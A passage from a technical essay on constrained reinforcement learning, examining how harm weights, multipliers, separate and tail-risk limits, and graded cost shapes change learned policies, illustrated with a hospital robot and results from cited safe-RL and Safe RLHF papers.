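Weighting an injury as 50 scuffs is a judgment that may be wrong. The following table shows what happens when only the injury weight changes and the budget stays at 0.1.

| Injury weight | Best policy | Reward | Injuries per 100 rounds |
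|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | always B | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 67% B, 33% C | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 50% B, 50% C | 9 | 2.5 |
| 5.9 | 34% B, 66% C | 8.03 | 1.7 |
| 6.1 | 50% A, 50% C | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% A, 50% C | 8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50% A, 50% C | 8 | 0 |

Up to a weight of 2, B fits within the budget on every round. Between 2 and 6, the robot can take B on only a fraction 2/w of its rounds, so injuries per 100 rounds fall gradually as 10/w. At 6, routes A and B earn the same reward per unit of budget used. Just above 6, A earns more per unit, and injuries drop from about 1.7 to 0. Raising the weight further has no effect. A designer's choice between 5 and 7 therefore determines whether patients get hurt, while the choice between 50 and 5,000 makes no difference, at least with this budget.

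The reward hardly changes at the jump, and the weighted cost is 0.1 on both sides of it. If she watches only those two curves during training, she will not notice that the robot has switched to a different kind of harm.

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that this pattern is general in reinforcement learning without constraints. If every reward changes by at most ε, the best achievable total changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. The best policy has no such guarantee and can change abruptly wherever several actions tie. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example in which the reward is a constant times the agent's position. Changing the constant usually leaves the best policy the same, but when the constant changes sign, the best direction switches between left and right.

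Xu's theorem doesn't cover budgets, but for any fixed λ the training loop solves a problem of the kind it does cover. In the hospital example, A, B and C tie at w = 6 and λ = 20. After the penalty, A is worth 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6, B is worth 12 − 20 × 0.3 = 6, and C is worth 6. Any slight change in the injury weight breaks the tie for or against B.

Xu also shows that entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. In the hospital example, the robot causes 2 injuries per 100 rounds at an injury weight of 5 and none at a weight of 7. Adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 changes these figures to about 1.4 and 0.4. The injury rate then falls gradually rather than suddenly as the injury weight rises, but the robot injures some patients at a weight where it would otherwise have injured none.

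The jump is somewhat less alarming than it looks. If the right weight is 6.1 and the designer uses 5.9, the robot's true average cost is about 0.103 instead of 0.1. By her own values this is a tiny loss, because close to the tie she considers ten scuffs about as bad as 1.7 injuries. Using 5.9 when the right weight is 50 is a serious mistake, because the true cost is then about 0.85, more than eight times the budget. So a small error in the weight can change the robot's behaviour completely but barely raise the true cost, while a large error can raise it greatly or, above 6, not at all. To find out which case she is in, the designer has to retrain the robot with several weights and compare each type of harm separately.

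### Why the best policy may be random

In two of the three cases above, the best policy chooses between routes at random, because the constraint limits an average. Each fixed route gives one combination of average cost and average reward, and mixing two routes gives every combination on the straight line between them. If the budget falls between the costs of two routes, the robot does best by mixing them in the proportion that uses up the budget exactly.

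Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a version of this for long-running systems with a finite number of states and a single limit on average cost. If any policy can meet the limit, the best policy that does so is either deterministic or equivalent to tossing a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies. Extra limits can require more mixing. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) takes from Feinberg and Rothblum the result that a problem with W constraints has an optimal solution that picks at random, once at the start, from W + 1 deterministic policies. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses a related theorem that limits the number of randomised actions in an optimal policy to the number of constraints.

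The multiplier can't produce the right mixture by itself. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the best multipliers as conversion factors that merge several objectives into one, and explains why merging them is not enough. At the best λ, the policies in the mixture have equal value. With d = 0.5, A and B are both worth about 9.83 after the penalty, so always taking A, always taking B and every mixture of the two are equally good solutions to the merged problem. Training favours B on every round if λ is slightly too low, and A on every round if λ is slightly too high.

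In the post's simulation of a similar choice between two actions, the correct answer is to take each half the time. When λ changed faster than the policy, the policy settled on that mix. When λ changed more slowly, the policy kept swinging between extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers that separate the two speeds use this slower λ. If a hospital robot's training ended at the wrong extreme, the robot would take B on every round, at five times its budget. The designer should catch this if she tests the final policy, but not if she relies on an average over the last part of training.

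Even the correct mixture is hard to defend when one of the options could cause serious harm. Randomising between A and C only changes how often the robot scuffs a wall, but randomising between A and B means that on 13% of rounds the robot takes a route on which it may knock someone over, when a route that injures nobody was available. If a patient were injured, the hospital would have to tell them that the robot was within its budget. According to the post, randomisation is often "just too hard to sell" because it raises questions of accountability and explainability.

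The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose a manufacturer randomly assigns each hospital a policy at installation, instead of letting the robot choose a route on every round. About 13 hospitals in 100 get a robot that always takes B and injures five patients per 100 rounds, and the others get one that injures nobody. The expected cost across all hospitals is the same as before, so either both arrangements satisfy the constraint or neither does.

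Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how far an agent's worst episodes can depart from such averages. Their agents played versions of Craftax, a survival game, in which harmful acts such as killing harmless animals improve the score. One group trained with fixed penalty weights and another with a penalty multiplier that changed during training. For a third group, the score stopped counting once an episode exceeded its allowance of violations. The methods were indistinguishable on average reward and average violations. Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average rewards and an allowance of one violation per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the agents with the per-episode rule averaged 1.04 violations, those with the multiplier 1.14, and those with fixed weights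 2.20. The agents with the multiplier therefore exceeded the allowance only slightly. Every violation counted equally in these experiments, so they don't show how the methods handle harms of different severity.

The designer could forbid randomness. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) argues that policies that meet a budget on average can behave undesirably, like a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies, he argues, are more predictable. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, but McMahan gives an algorithm that gets as close to the best as the designer likes in polynomial time. In the hospital with d = 0.5, the best deterministic policy is always to take A, which gives up 0.26 of reward and injures nobody.

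This doesn't make it any safer to guess the weights. With d = 0.1 and no mixing, the robot takes B on every round if the injury weight is 2 or less, and C on every round if it is higher. The jump now comes at a weight of 2 instead of 6, and it is larger. Raising the weight past 2 cuts injuries from five per 100 rounds to none and halves the reward from 12 to 6.

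## The case for giving each kind of harm its own limit

On a single severity scale with a budget of 0.5, the hospital robot used the allowance it didn't need for scuffs on a route where it injured patients. The designer can close that loophole by limiting each harm separately. If N_scuff and N_injury are the average numbers of scuffs and injuries per round, the constraint becomes

N_scuff(π) ≤ d_scuff and N_injury(π) ≤ d_injury

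Separate limits reflect the view that different kinds of harm shouldn't share a budget, because preventing any number of scuffed walls doesn't make up for a broken wrist. They also seem to spare the designer from deciding how many scuffs equal one injury, although the training algorithm ends up setting a ratio anyway.

### Separate budgets

Suppose the hospital accepts up to 0.5 scuffs and 0.001 injuries per round, or one injury in 1,000 rounds. As before, route A earns 10 with a 0.2 chance of a scuff, B earns 12 with a 0.05 chance of an injury, and C earns 6 and causes no harm. If the robot takes B on a share p of its rounds, the injury limit requires 0.05p ≤ 0.001, so p can be at most 0.02. The best policy therefore takes B on 2% of rounds and A on the rest. It earns 10.04 and causes 0.196 scuffs per round, well under the scuff limit.

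The single-scale policy earned a reward of 10.26 and injured 0.65 patients per 100 rounds. Separate limits lower the reward by 0.22 and cut injuries to 0.1 per 100 rounds. A single scale with a budget of 0.5 could produce the same policy, but only with an injury weight of 304, which the designer can't calculate until she knows how often the robot scuffs the wall on route A. With separate limits, she can set the injury limit at 0.001 per round before anyone builds the robot, and an inspector can check it against the accident book.

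The multipliers reintroduce the exchange rate. The algorithm now adjusts one multiplier for each limit, and trains the robot on its reward minus λ_scuff for every scuff and λ_injury for every injury. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the multiplier in a language-model version of this problem a "shadow price for harmfulness". In the hospital, moving one round from A to B earns 2 more units of reward and adds 0.05 injuries, so λ_injury is 2/0.05 = 40. Scuffs are below their limit, so λ_scuff is zero.

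Now suppose the facilities manager wants less repainting and cuts the scuff limit to 0.1. The robot can then take A on only half its rounds, and it takes C on most of the others.

| Scuff limit | Injury limit | Best policy | Reward | Price of a scuff | Price of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 98% A, 2% B | 10.04 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 50% A, 2% B, 48% C | 8.12 | 20 | 120 |

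A decision about paint has tripled the penalty for an injury and made it equal to the penalty for six scuffs. Before, the robot would have scraped the wall any number of times to avoid an injury, as long as it stayed within the scuff limit. Now training would discourage it from scraping the wall ten times to avoid an injury, because the penalty is 200 for ten scuffs and 120 for an injury. Nobody chose the ratio of six, and a designer who would have chosen 50 may never find out that training used it.

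This objection is weaker than it sounds, because both limits hold however the penalty weights change. The robot still injures no more than one patient in 1,000 rounds. But the hospital loses any assurance that the robot makes sensible trade-offs between harms within those limits.

### Putting harms in strict order

A designer who doesn't want to give harms numerical weights can rank them instead. Under a strict priority ordering, the robot first minimises injuries, then minimises scuffs among the policies that are left, and then maximises reward. Routes A and C cause no injuries, and only C also causes no scuffs, so the robot always takes C and earns 6. Reward doesn't affect the choice, because only one policy is left after the first two steps.

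Minimising a harm tends to have this effect, since exact ties are rare outside small examples. Suppose route C passes a busy lift and has a one-in-a-million chance of an injury, while route A has none. The robot then always takes A. If the risks were reversed, it would always take C, however many deliveries arrived late. The designer couldn't measure such a difference. In 10,000 simulated rounds, neither route would be likely to produce an injury, and a single injury would decide the ranking. In effect, a priority ordering gives injuries an infinite weight relative to scuffs, and scuffs an infinite weight relative to reward.

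Replacing the second step with a limit makes the ordering much more usable. If the robot has to avoid all injuries, keep scuffs to 0.5 per round and then maximise reward, it takes A every time and earns 10. She could also replace the first step with a small tolerance for injuries, but then she would have separate budgets again.

### Limits on the worst rounds

Separate budgets still limit averages, and an average can be low even when a few episodes are terrible. A limit on CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, constrains those bad episodes. But the algorithm then has to rank episodes from best to worst, so it again needs a severity scale, here 1 for a scuff and 50 for an injury.

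The earlier mix of 87% A and 13% B injures a patient on about 0.65% of rounds. The worst 1% of rounds therefore consists of that 0.65% at a cost of 50 and another 0.35% at a cost of 1:

CVaR = (0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 1) / 1 ≈ 33

The answer depends heavily on the fraction she picks.

| Worst fraction of rounds | Average cost over that fraction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 33 |
| 0.5% | 50 |

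Limiting expected cost to d also puts some limit on the tail. If costs can't be negative, the worst fraction ε of rounds contributes ε × CVaR to the average, and the other rounds can't offset this, so CVaR can't exceed d/ε. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives a version of this bound that also allows for estimation error. With d = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the bound is 50, which gives no protection in a hospital where the worst outcome has a cost of 50.

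If the designer instead limits the CVaR of the worst 1% to 1, the best policy is to take A every time. The worst 1% of rounds on A all involve scuffs, so the CVaR is exactly 1, and adding even a few injuries would push it over the limit. But the limit doesn't forbid injuries. A robot that took C on 99.6% of rounds and B on the other 0.4% would also have a CVaR of 1, and it would injure one patient in 5,000 rounds. This mixture would earn only 6.02, so taking A is better while A is open. If builders closed A, the mixture would be the best policy.

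Tails are also hard to measure. In a batch of 100 rounds, the worst 1% is a single round, and the 87/13 policy injures no one in slightly more than half of such batches. The measured CVaR would be 1 or less in those batches and 50 in the others. Keswani and colleagues try to reduce this problem by training a network to predict the whole distribution of future costs and averaging its predictions for the worst fraction, ε. They prove that if the predicted distribution has a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR is off by at most δ/√ε, which is ten times δ for the worst 1%.

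Keswani and colleagues' algorithm penalises the predicted CVaR and adjusts λ using the actual CVaR of recent episodes. It had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 25, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, while the alternative with the highest reward earned 2,948 at a cost of 40. They also changed how the agent learns to predict rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tail limit.

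The designer can also limit how often a round goes badly wrong. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, compares several limits on an episode's total cost D. One is a chance constraint, which requires P(D > c_max) ≤ α. With c_max = 1 and α = 0.001, this reproduces the 98/2 policy in the hospital. The injury weight then has no effect as long as it is above 1, because the constraint depends only on how often a round's total cost exceeds c_max, not by how much.

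Jiang and colleagues' method gives the agent a running total of its cost and subtracts a penalty only in episodes that exceed c_max. An ordinary multiplier penalises every cost, even in acceptable episodes. In the hospital with c_max = 1, scuffs would go unpenalised and B would be worth 12 − 2.5λ, so the robot would choose A every time for any λ above 0.8. Cost has no effect when λ is zero, and as λ grows without limit, the method approaches a ban on ever exceeding c_max.

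### A limit at every step

A state-wise constraint limits harm at each moment instead of in total. If the hospital rules that no single event may have a severity weight above 1, the robot can never take B, and A is the best policy. But this rule doesn't limit how often events happen, so the robot could scuff the wall a thousand times in a round without breaking it, and the hospital would still need a separate limit on total scuffs.

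Limiting the cost at each step of a long episode takes thousands of constraints, which is too many to train against. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an established trick to reduce them to one. The algorithm tracks the highest cost so far and records only increases in it. If the costs in an episode are 0, 1, 0, 50 and 1, it records 0, 1, 0, 49 and 0. These add up to 50, the highest single cost, so an ordinary algorithm for limiting totals can limit the maximum.

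In practice this limits the expected maximum, which is again an average over episodes. In the hospital, where each round has at most one harmful event, the maximum equals the total, so a limit of 0.5 on its average still permits the 87/13 policy. Sun and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit to zero. They also train with a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, and the cost measures how much more dangerous the robot's own choice would have been. The robot can learn from graded costs without hitting anything, but the filter needs a simulator that predicts the result of each action exactly.

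Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, set a limit in between. They require the expected future harm to stay below the limit in every situation the agent can reach, and after every action it might take there. Once the hospital robot starts on route B, the expected harm is 0.05 injuries, 50 times the limit of 0.001. The robot can't take B even on 2% of rounds, because harmless rounds elsewhere no longer offset that harm. Zhou and colleagues prefer this to a limit on each event because some risk is unavoidable in traffic. A car entering a narrow road has to negotiate with oncoming drivers, and a ban on every risky position would stop it from learning how.

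### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

Averaging is a bigger problem when costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, where the cost model scores harmless responses below zero. Suppose a chatbot answers three questions. Its replies about a cake recipe and a train timetable both score −3, and its reply about mixing dangerous chemicals scores +5. The average is about −0.33, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero. If training lowers the scores of the two harmless replies to −4, the third can rise to +8 and the chatbot will still meet the limit, even though the harmless replies do nothing to protect the user who asked about chemicals.

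Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why researchers accept a limit on the average. They first require c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and reply y, then replace this with a limit on the average because a neural network can hardly satisfy a condition on every possible response.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the offsetting "safety compensation" and removes it by changing the cost to max(C, 0). The three scores become 0, 0 and 5, which average 1.67, so the chatbot now fails. With no negative costs left, this is the zero-budget case again, and one limit on the average has the same effect as a limit on each response. In the paper's comparison, Safe RLHF's ordinary average didn't make the model safe enough, and the rectified version did better.

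The sizes of the positive scores still affect training, because a reply that scores 5 changes the model more than one that scores 0.1. They also matter if the model never quite reaches zero, which seems likely for any real chatbot.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that a model can pass in training and fail on new prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

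1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the model to be helpful while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below the limit. The margin is larger when costs vary more.
3. It runs the model on the test prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

If later prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the limit is then at most δ, which the user chooses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF released no unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would produce no unsafe model about 4% of the time. In single trials with five limits, HC-RLHF met all of them and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more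 harmful on 29.

HC-RLHF lets low harm scores offset high ones, because its guarantee covers the average. Suppose the test set has 4,000 prompts, and the replies score −3, −3 and +5 in equal proportions. With δ = 0.1, the upper confidence bound is about −0.26, so a chatbot that gives harmful replies to a third of the prompts passes. The margin for variation doesn't help much, since it shrinks as the test set grows.

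The zero point is also uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between responses, without Safe RLHF's extra terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the fit unchanged, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

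*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new model with a reference model and aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold t, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to produce a cost above t. If the reference scores −1, −1 and 2 on the three questions and the new model scores −3, −3 and 5, the new model has a lower average cost. It still fails, however safe its first two replies are, because its third has a cost above 3 and the reference never exceeds 3.

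RAD can also put extra weight on the worst part of the distribution, which lets it control a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. However, its standard is relative to the reference model, so if that model sometimes explains how to mix the chemicals, the new one may do so just as often.

### Training against several limits

Every additional limit makes training harder. With a single limit, raising λ never raises the average cost, as Chittepu and colleagues prove for their language-model setting, so a binary search can find the right λ. This search no longer works with two limits because the multipliers interact. For example, raising the multiplier on scuffs can push the hospital robot from A to B and increase injuries.

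*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the limits' gradients, the directions in which each limit pushes the policy during training. Two limits are redundant if they push in nearly the same direction, and conflicting if they push in nearly opposite directions. Adding up redundant gradients makes the agent too cautious, while conflicting gradients can trap it in a poor policy.

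GradS, the method Yao and colleagues propose, takes the limits in random order and keeps each one only if it neither duplicates nor opposes those already kept. It then picks the gradient of one kept limit at random for the update and scales it down according to how many limits it discarded. Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots with three binary costs, one for leaving an area or hitting obstacles, one for going too fast and one for going too slowly. The following results are for a car that earns reward by driving in a circle under all three limits, averaged over four training algorithms. A cost of 1 means the most violated limit is exactly met.

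| How training combines the limits | Reward | Cost relative to the most violated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all gradients | 22 | 2.94 |
| Uses only the most violated limit | 5 | 2.73 |
| Picks a limit at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| GradS | 197 | 0.72 |

The minimum speed causes most of the difficulty. When PPO added up the gradients, the car earned a reward of 137 under the other two limits and met both. With the minimum speed as a third limit, it earned 18 and exceeded its worst limit threefold. With GradS, it earned 221 under two limits and 199 under three. But in a task where the car has to reach a goal, its reward with GradS fell from 30.6 to 2.2 when Yao and colleagues added the third limit.

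Another experiment increased the number of limits in a task with a rolling ball. Methods that add up all gradients or use only the most violated limit did not reliably learn safe policies, while GradS performed consistently. But the new limits were close variants of the existing ones, with slightly different speeds and boundaries, and GradS removes this kind of redundancy. It would be harder to handle ten different kinds of harm in a hospital.

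GradS also doesn't account for severity. If the limits on injuries and late deliveries conflict, which one training ignores in that update depends on the random order. A designer who uses GradS would probably want to exempt the injury limit from this random selection, because the limit protects patients only if training enforces it.

Zhou and colleagues' method, objective suppression, reduces the influence of the task reward when the agent predicts harm. It multiplies the reward term by exp(−κQ), where Q is the total predicted harm and κ is a constant. If Q and κ are both 1, the reward counts for 37% of its usual value. Each harm also has its own penalty term, which grows with the predicted risk of that harm. Zhou and colleagues combined this with Recovery RL, an existing method that hands control to a separate recovery policy when the agent is in danger.

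| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, fixed penalties | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 collapses |
| Ant, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 collapses |
| Ant, with suppression (κ = 3) | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 collapses |
| Ant, with suppression (κ = 1) | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 collapses |
| Driving, fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 out of lane |
| Driving, Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 out of lane |
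| Driving, with suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 out of lane |

In the driving simulator, suppression cut collisions by about two thirds and lane departures by about 60% compared with Recovery RL. It also lost a third of the reward, though Zhou and colleagues call this loss "small". Each driving figure comes from only three training runs. On the company's driving data, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by only 2% but harsh braking by 38%.

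Giving each harm a separate term doesn't remove the need for weights, as the ant example shows. The ant is a simulated four-legged robot that has to avoid obstacles without falling over. Recovery RL was extremely sensitive to the weight on collapsing. When that weight was high, the robot ran into obstacles, and when it was low, the robot collapsed in front of them. Suppression made this easier to manage, but the setting with the fewest collisions also had the most collapses. Choosing a setting still requires deciding whether 3.6 fewer collisions justify 0.12 more collapses.

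### Two tiers

Since training gets harder with every limit, the designer may want to keep separate limits for the few harms she would never trade off against others, and weigh the rest on one scale. In the hospital, injuries would have a limit of zero, while scuffs, dropped trays and spilled linen would share a graded budget of 0.5. The robot then takes A on every round and earns 10. Staff can disagree about whether a dropped tray is as bad as three scuffs or five without putting a patient at risk, and nobody has to choose a weight for injuries. Jiang and colleagues extend their method to mixtures of this kind, such as one limit on the average of one cost and another on the CVaR of a second cost.

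The top tier's limit has to be achievable. If builders closed A and C, no policy that makes deliveries would meet a limit of zero injuries, and the designer would need a fallback, such as stopping the robot. She also has to decide which harms belong in the top tier. If she includes bruises, the robot may stay out of every corridor with people in it. If she leaves them in the lower tier, the robot can bruise patients as long as it causes few enough scuffs to stay within that tier's limit. With tiers, she doesn't have to decide how many scuffs equal a broken wrist, but she still has to judge how serious a bruise is.

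## What graded costs do to learned behaviour in control tasks

Besides setting a severity weight for a harm such as a bruise, the designer often has to choose how steeply the cost rises with the degree of harm. The steepness affects which violations the agent chooses over others, and can make a safe policy easier or harder to learn.

### Short deep violations and long shallow ones

Suppose a car can exceed a speed limit by 10 km/h for 1 second or by 1 km/h for 10 seconds. Let the cost per second be v^p, where v is the excess speed in km/h and p sets the shape of the cost curve.

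| Cost per second | 10 km/h over for 1 s | 1 km/h over for 10 s | Cheaper violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (p = 0) | 1 | 10 | short and deep |
| Linear (p = 1) | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Squared (p = 2) | 100 | 10 | long and shallow |

Both violations gain the car the same distance, about 2.8 metres, so a reward for progress gives the agent no reason to prefer either one. The shape of the cost decides. If the agent wants to gain a distance D at a constant excess speed v, it needs D/v seconds, and the violation costs

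v^p · D/v = D · v^(p−1)

With a binary cost, the total cost is D/v, which falls as the car speeds up, so the agent does best to drive as fast as it can and shorten the violation. With a linear cost, the total is D at any speed. With a squared cost, it is D · v, so the agent does best to spread the excess over all the time it has.

A binary cost therefore penalises deep violations less than shallow ones wherever depth makes them shorter. Measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as Eckel and colleagues propose, doesn't fix this, since it would rate the slower car as ten times worse. Their objection that cumulative costs equate rare severe events with frequent mild ones applies exactly to the linear cost here.

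Squaring the excess speed isn't automatically right either. Suppose a robot works in a hospital corridor with a limit of one metre per second. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the robot's total speed, not of its excess over the limit. If the robot carries 1 unit of energy at the limit, it carries 1.21 units at 1.1 metres per second and 4 units at two. The additional energy is therefore 0.21 units in one case and 3 in the other, a ratio of about 14. A linear cost gives a ratio of 10 and a squared cost gives 100, so the linear cost is much closer if damage is proportional to energy.

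Control engineers faced the same choice in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly uses a model of the system to plan a short way ahead. After a disturbance, there may be no plan that respects every limit. One remedy is to drop the limits for part of the plan until the rest can be met, but Zeilinger, who works on softened limits, warns that this can lead to large violations. In 1995, Zheng and Morari suggested penalising only the largest violation in the plan. In the speeding example, the penalty would be 10 for the short violation and 1 for the long one, because this method ignores duration. Scokaert and Rawlings showed in 1999 that this penalty could perform poorly and be hard to tune. They instead penalised the sum of the violations' sizes, which accounts for both size and duration.

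### A different best policy, or an easier one to find

A reinforcement learning agent has to discover the consequences of a cost by trial and error, whereas a planner with an accurate model can compute them directly. The shape of the cost can therefore change the agent's behaviour in two ways.

A graded cost can change which policy is best, as in the speeding example, and that effect would remain however long training lasted. It can instead leave the best policy unchanged and make it easier to find. With a binary collision cost, a robot one centimetre from a patient gets the same cost of 0 as a robot ten metres away, so it has to hit people to learn where the danger is. A cost that varies between neighbouring situations gives the robot information on almost every round.

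Comparing policies on reward and binary violation count can often help explain what a graded cost did. If a policy trained with a graded cost earns more reward than the binary-cost policy and commits fewer violations by the binary count, it is better by the binary standard too. Training with the binary cost had therefore failed to find a better policy that existed, and the graded cost helped the agent learn. If violations and reward both fall, the graded cost may have changed the trade-off between them, or it may only have made the agent more cautious.

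Neither pattern shows whether the agent replaced deep violations with shallow ones. To find out, a researcher would have to hold reward equal and report the depth and duration of violations separately, which the experiments below don't do.

### Three penalty shapes in a power network

The cleanest experiment on the shape of a penalty comes from voltage control in power networks. Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage in a local network out of its permitted range, and the panels' inverters can correct it by producing or absorbing reactive power, which wastes some energy. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) treated each inverter as an agent. The agents shared one reward, which subtracted a voltage penalty and a smaller penalty for reactive power. The voltage had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times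 its nominal value.

Wang and colleagues kept this goal fixed and changed only the shape of the voltage penalty:

- The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the nominal value, so it pushes just as hard inside the permitted range as outside it.
- The L2 penalty grows with the square of the distance. It pushes gently near the nominal value, but may be slow to bring the voltage back when it is out of range.
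- The bowl-shaped penalty, which they designed themselves, is steep outside the range and flattens out towards the nominal value.

They trained seven algorithms with each shape on networks of 33, 141 and 322 connection points, with 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. They measured the power lost and the share of time steps at which every point was within range.

On the 141-point network, L1 kept the voltage in range most often but also lost the most power, while the bowl kept it in range nearly as often and lost little. L1 changed the trade-off because it rewards agents for correcting harmless deviations, and they spent power doing so. On the 322-point network, L2 was best on both measures, although it had been worst on the two smaller networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that its gentler slope makes it easier for many agents to adapt to one another, which would mean that the shape affected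 how well they learned. They recommend a different shape for each network.

A later paper on the same simulator, *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024), used the two larger networks and found that L1 performed best in most experiments. It used a different learning method, and on the 141-point network it set the weight on reactive power to 0.01, whereas Wang and colleagues had used 0.1. The best shape therefore probably depends on the algorithm and the other weights as well as the network.

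Squaring a deviation of 0.05 gives 0.0025, so changing from L1 to L2 also makes the voltage penalty much weaker relative to the power penalty, unless the designer rescales the result. The share of time in range is itself a binary measure that counts a voltage of 1.051 the same as one of 1.2, so the experiment can't show which penalty shape produced the deepest violations.

### Searching for a cost function

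When the cost budget is zero, a graded cost can't change the best policy unless it is positive in situations where the binary cost is zero. Yet common safe reinforcement learning algorithms fail to eliminate violations. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) looked for a cost function that would let these algorithms achieve zero violations.

The experiments used Safety Gym and two algorithms: PPO with a multiplier that changes during training, and CPO, which ignores reward whenever it finds no nearby policy within the cost budget. Both algorithms brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the budget, but with a budget of zero they still committed some violations after training had settled.

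Setting a negative budget, which no policy can meet, left reward with almost no influence on CPO. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward dropped significantly. PPO didn't improve, because its multiplier already rises whenever there is any violation.

He and colleagues then tried proximity costs written by hand. If D_t is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t, the main one was

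c_t = max(D_{t−1} − D_t, 0)

so every step towards the nearest hazard had a cost. CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward suffered. PPO ended near zero with a satisfactory reward. Taken literally, a zero budget on this cost forbids the robot ever to move closer to the nearest hazard, which leaves it few ways across a cluttered room. CPO enforced the rule more strictly, and PPO presumably did well because it didn't fully comply.

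Two variants were worse. When each step towards a hazard cost a flat 1, CPO reached zero violations and PPO nearly did, but reward collapsed for both. When He and colleagues allowed negative costs for moving away, neither algorithm reached zero. They blame the negative values, which make a zero budget meaningless. A short calculation shows how badly this cost works. Over an episode of T steps, the terms cancel:

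(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

If later costs are not discounted, the total cost depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so a robot that drives straight through a hazard has the same total as one that goes around it.

He and colleagues therefore automated the search. The cost function was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which took eight distance readings as input and produced an extra cost to add to the original one. The search repeated four steps:

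1. It started with 50 random cost networks.
2. It trained both CPO and PPO with each network, and measured the violations by the original cost.
3. It kept the five networks with the fewest violations. Once more than five reached zero, it chose the ones with the highest reward among them.
4. It made a new set of 50 by adding random noise to the survivors or rescaling them.

No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards and used a single task, in which a simple robot had to reach goals among hazards.

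He and colleagues then tested the winning cost function on three other tasks with the same robot, and on the original task with a car-like robot and a four-legged robot. PPO reached zero violations in all six settings. CPO reached zero in five, and on the four-legged robot it learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. The abstract's claim of zero violations in "all environments" is therefore slightly too strong. Reward was lower with the extra cost than without it.

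A map of the winning cost function shows a margin around each hazard, so the agent incurs a cost before it enters. Agents trained with a hand-tuned margin, labelled "3x", also had zero violations but earned much less reward. The search probably did better because it selected for reward among the networks that led to zero violations. When He and colleagues trained agents on the extra cost alone, the agents had far fewer violations than those trained on the original cost alone, but still had some.

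This is mainly evidence about learning, because the original budget already allowed no violations and the algorithms couldn't find a policy that complied. The extra cost led them to one by imposing a stricter constraint than the designer wanted, and the lost reward was one of the drawbacks. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its budget of zero, which may have helped, because the algorithms kept optimizing for safety.

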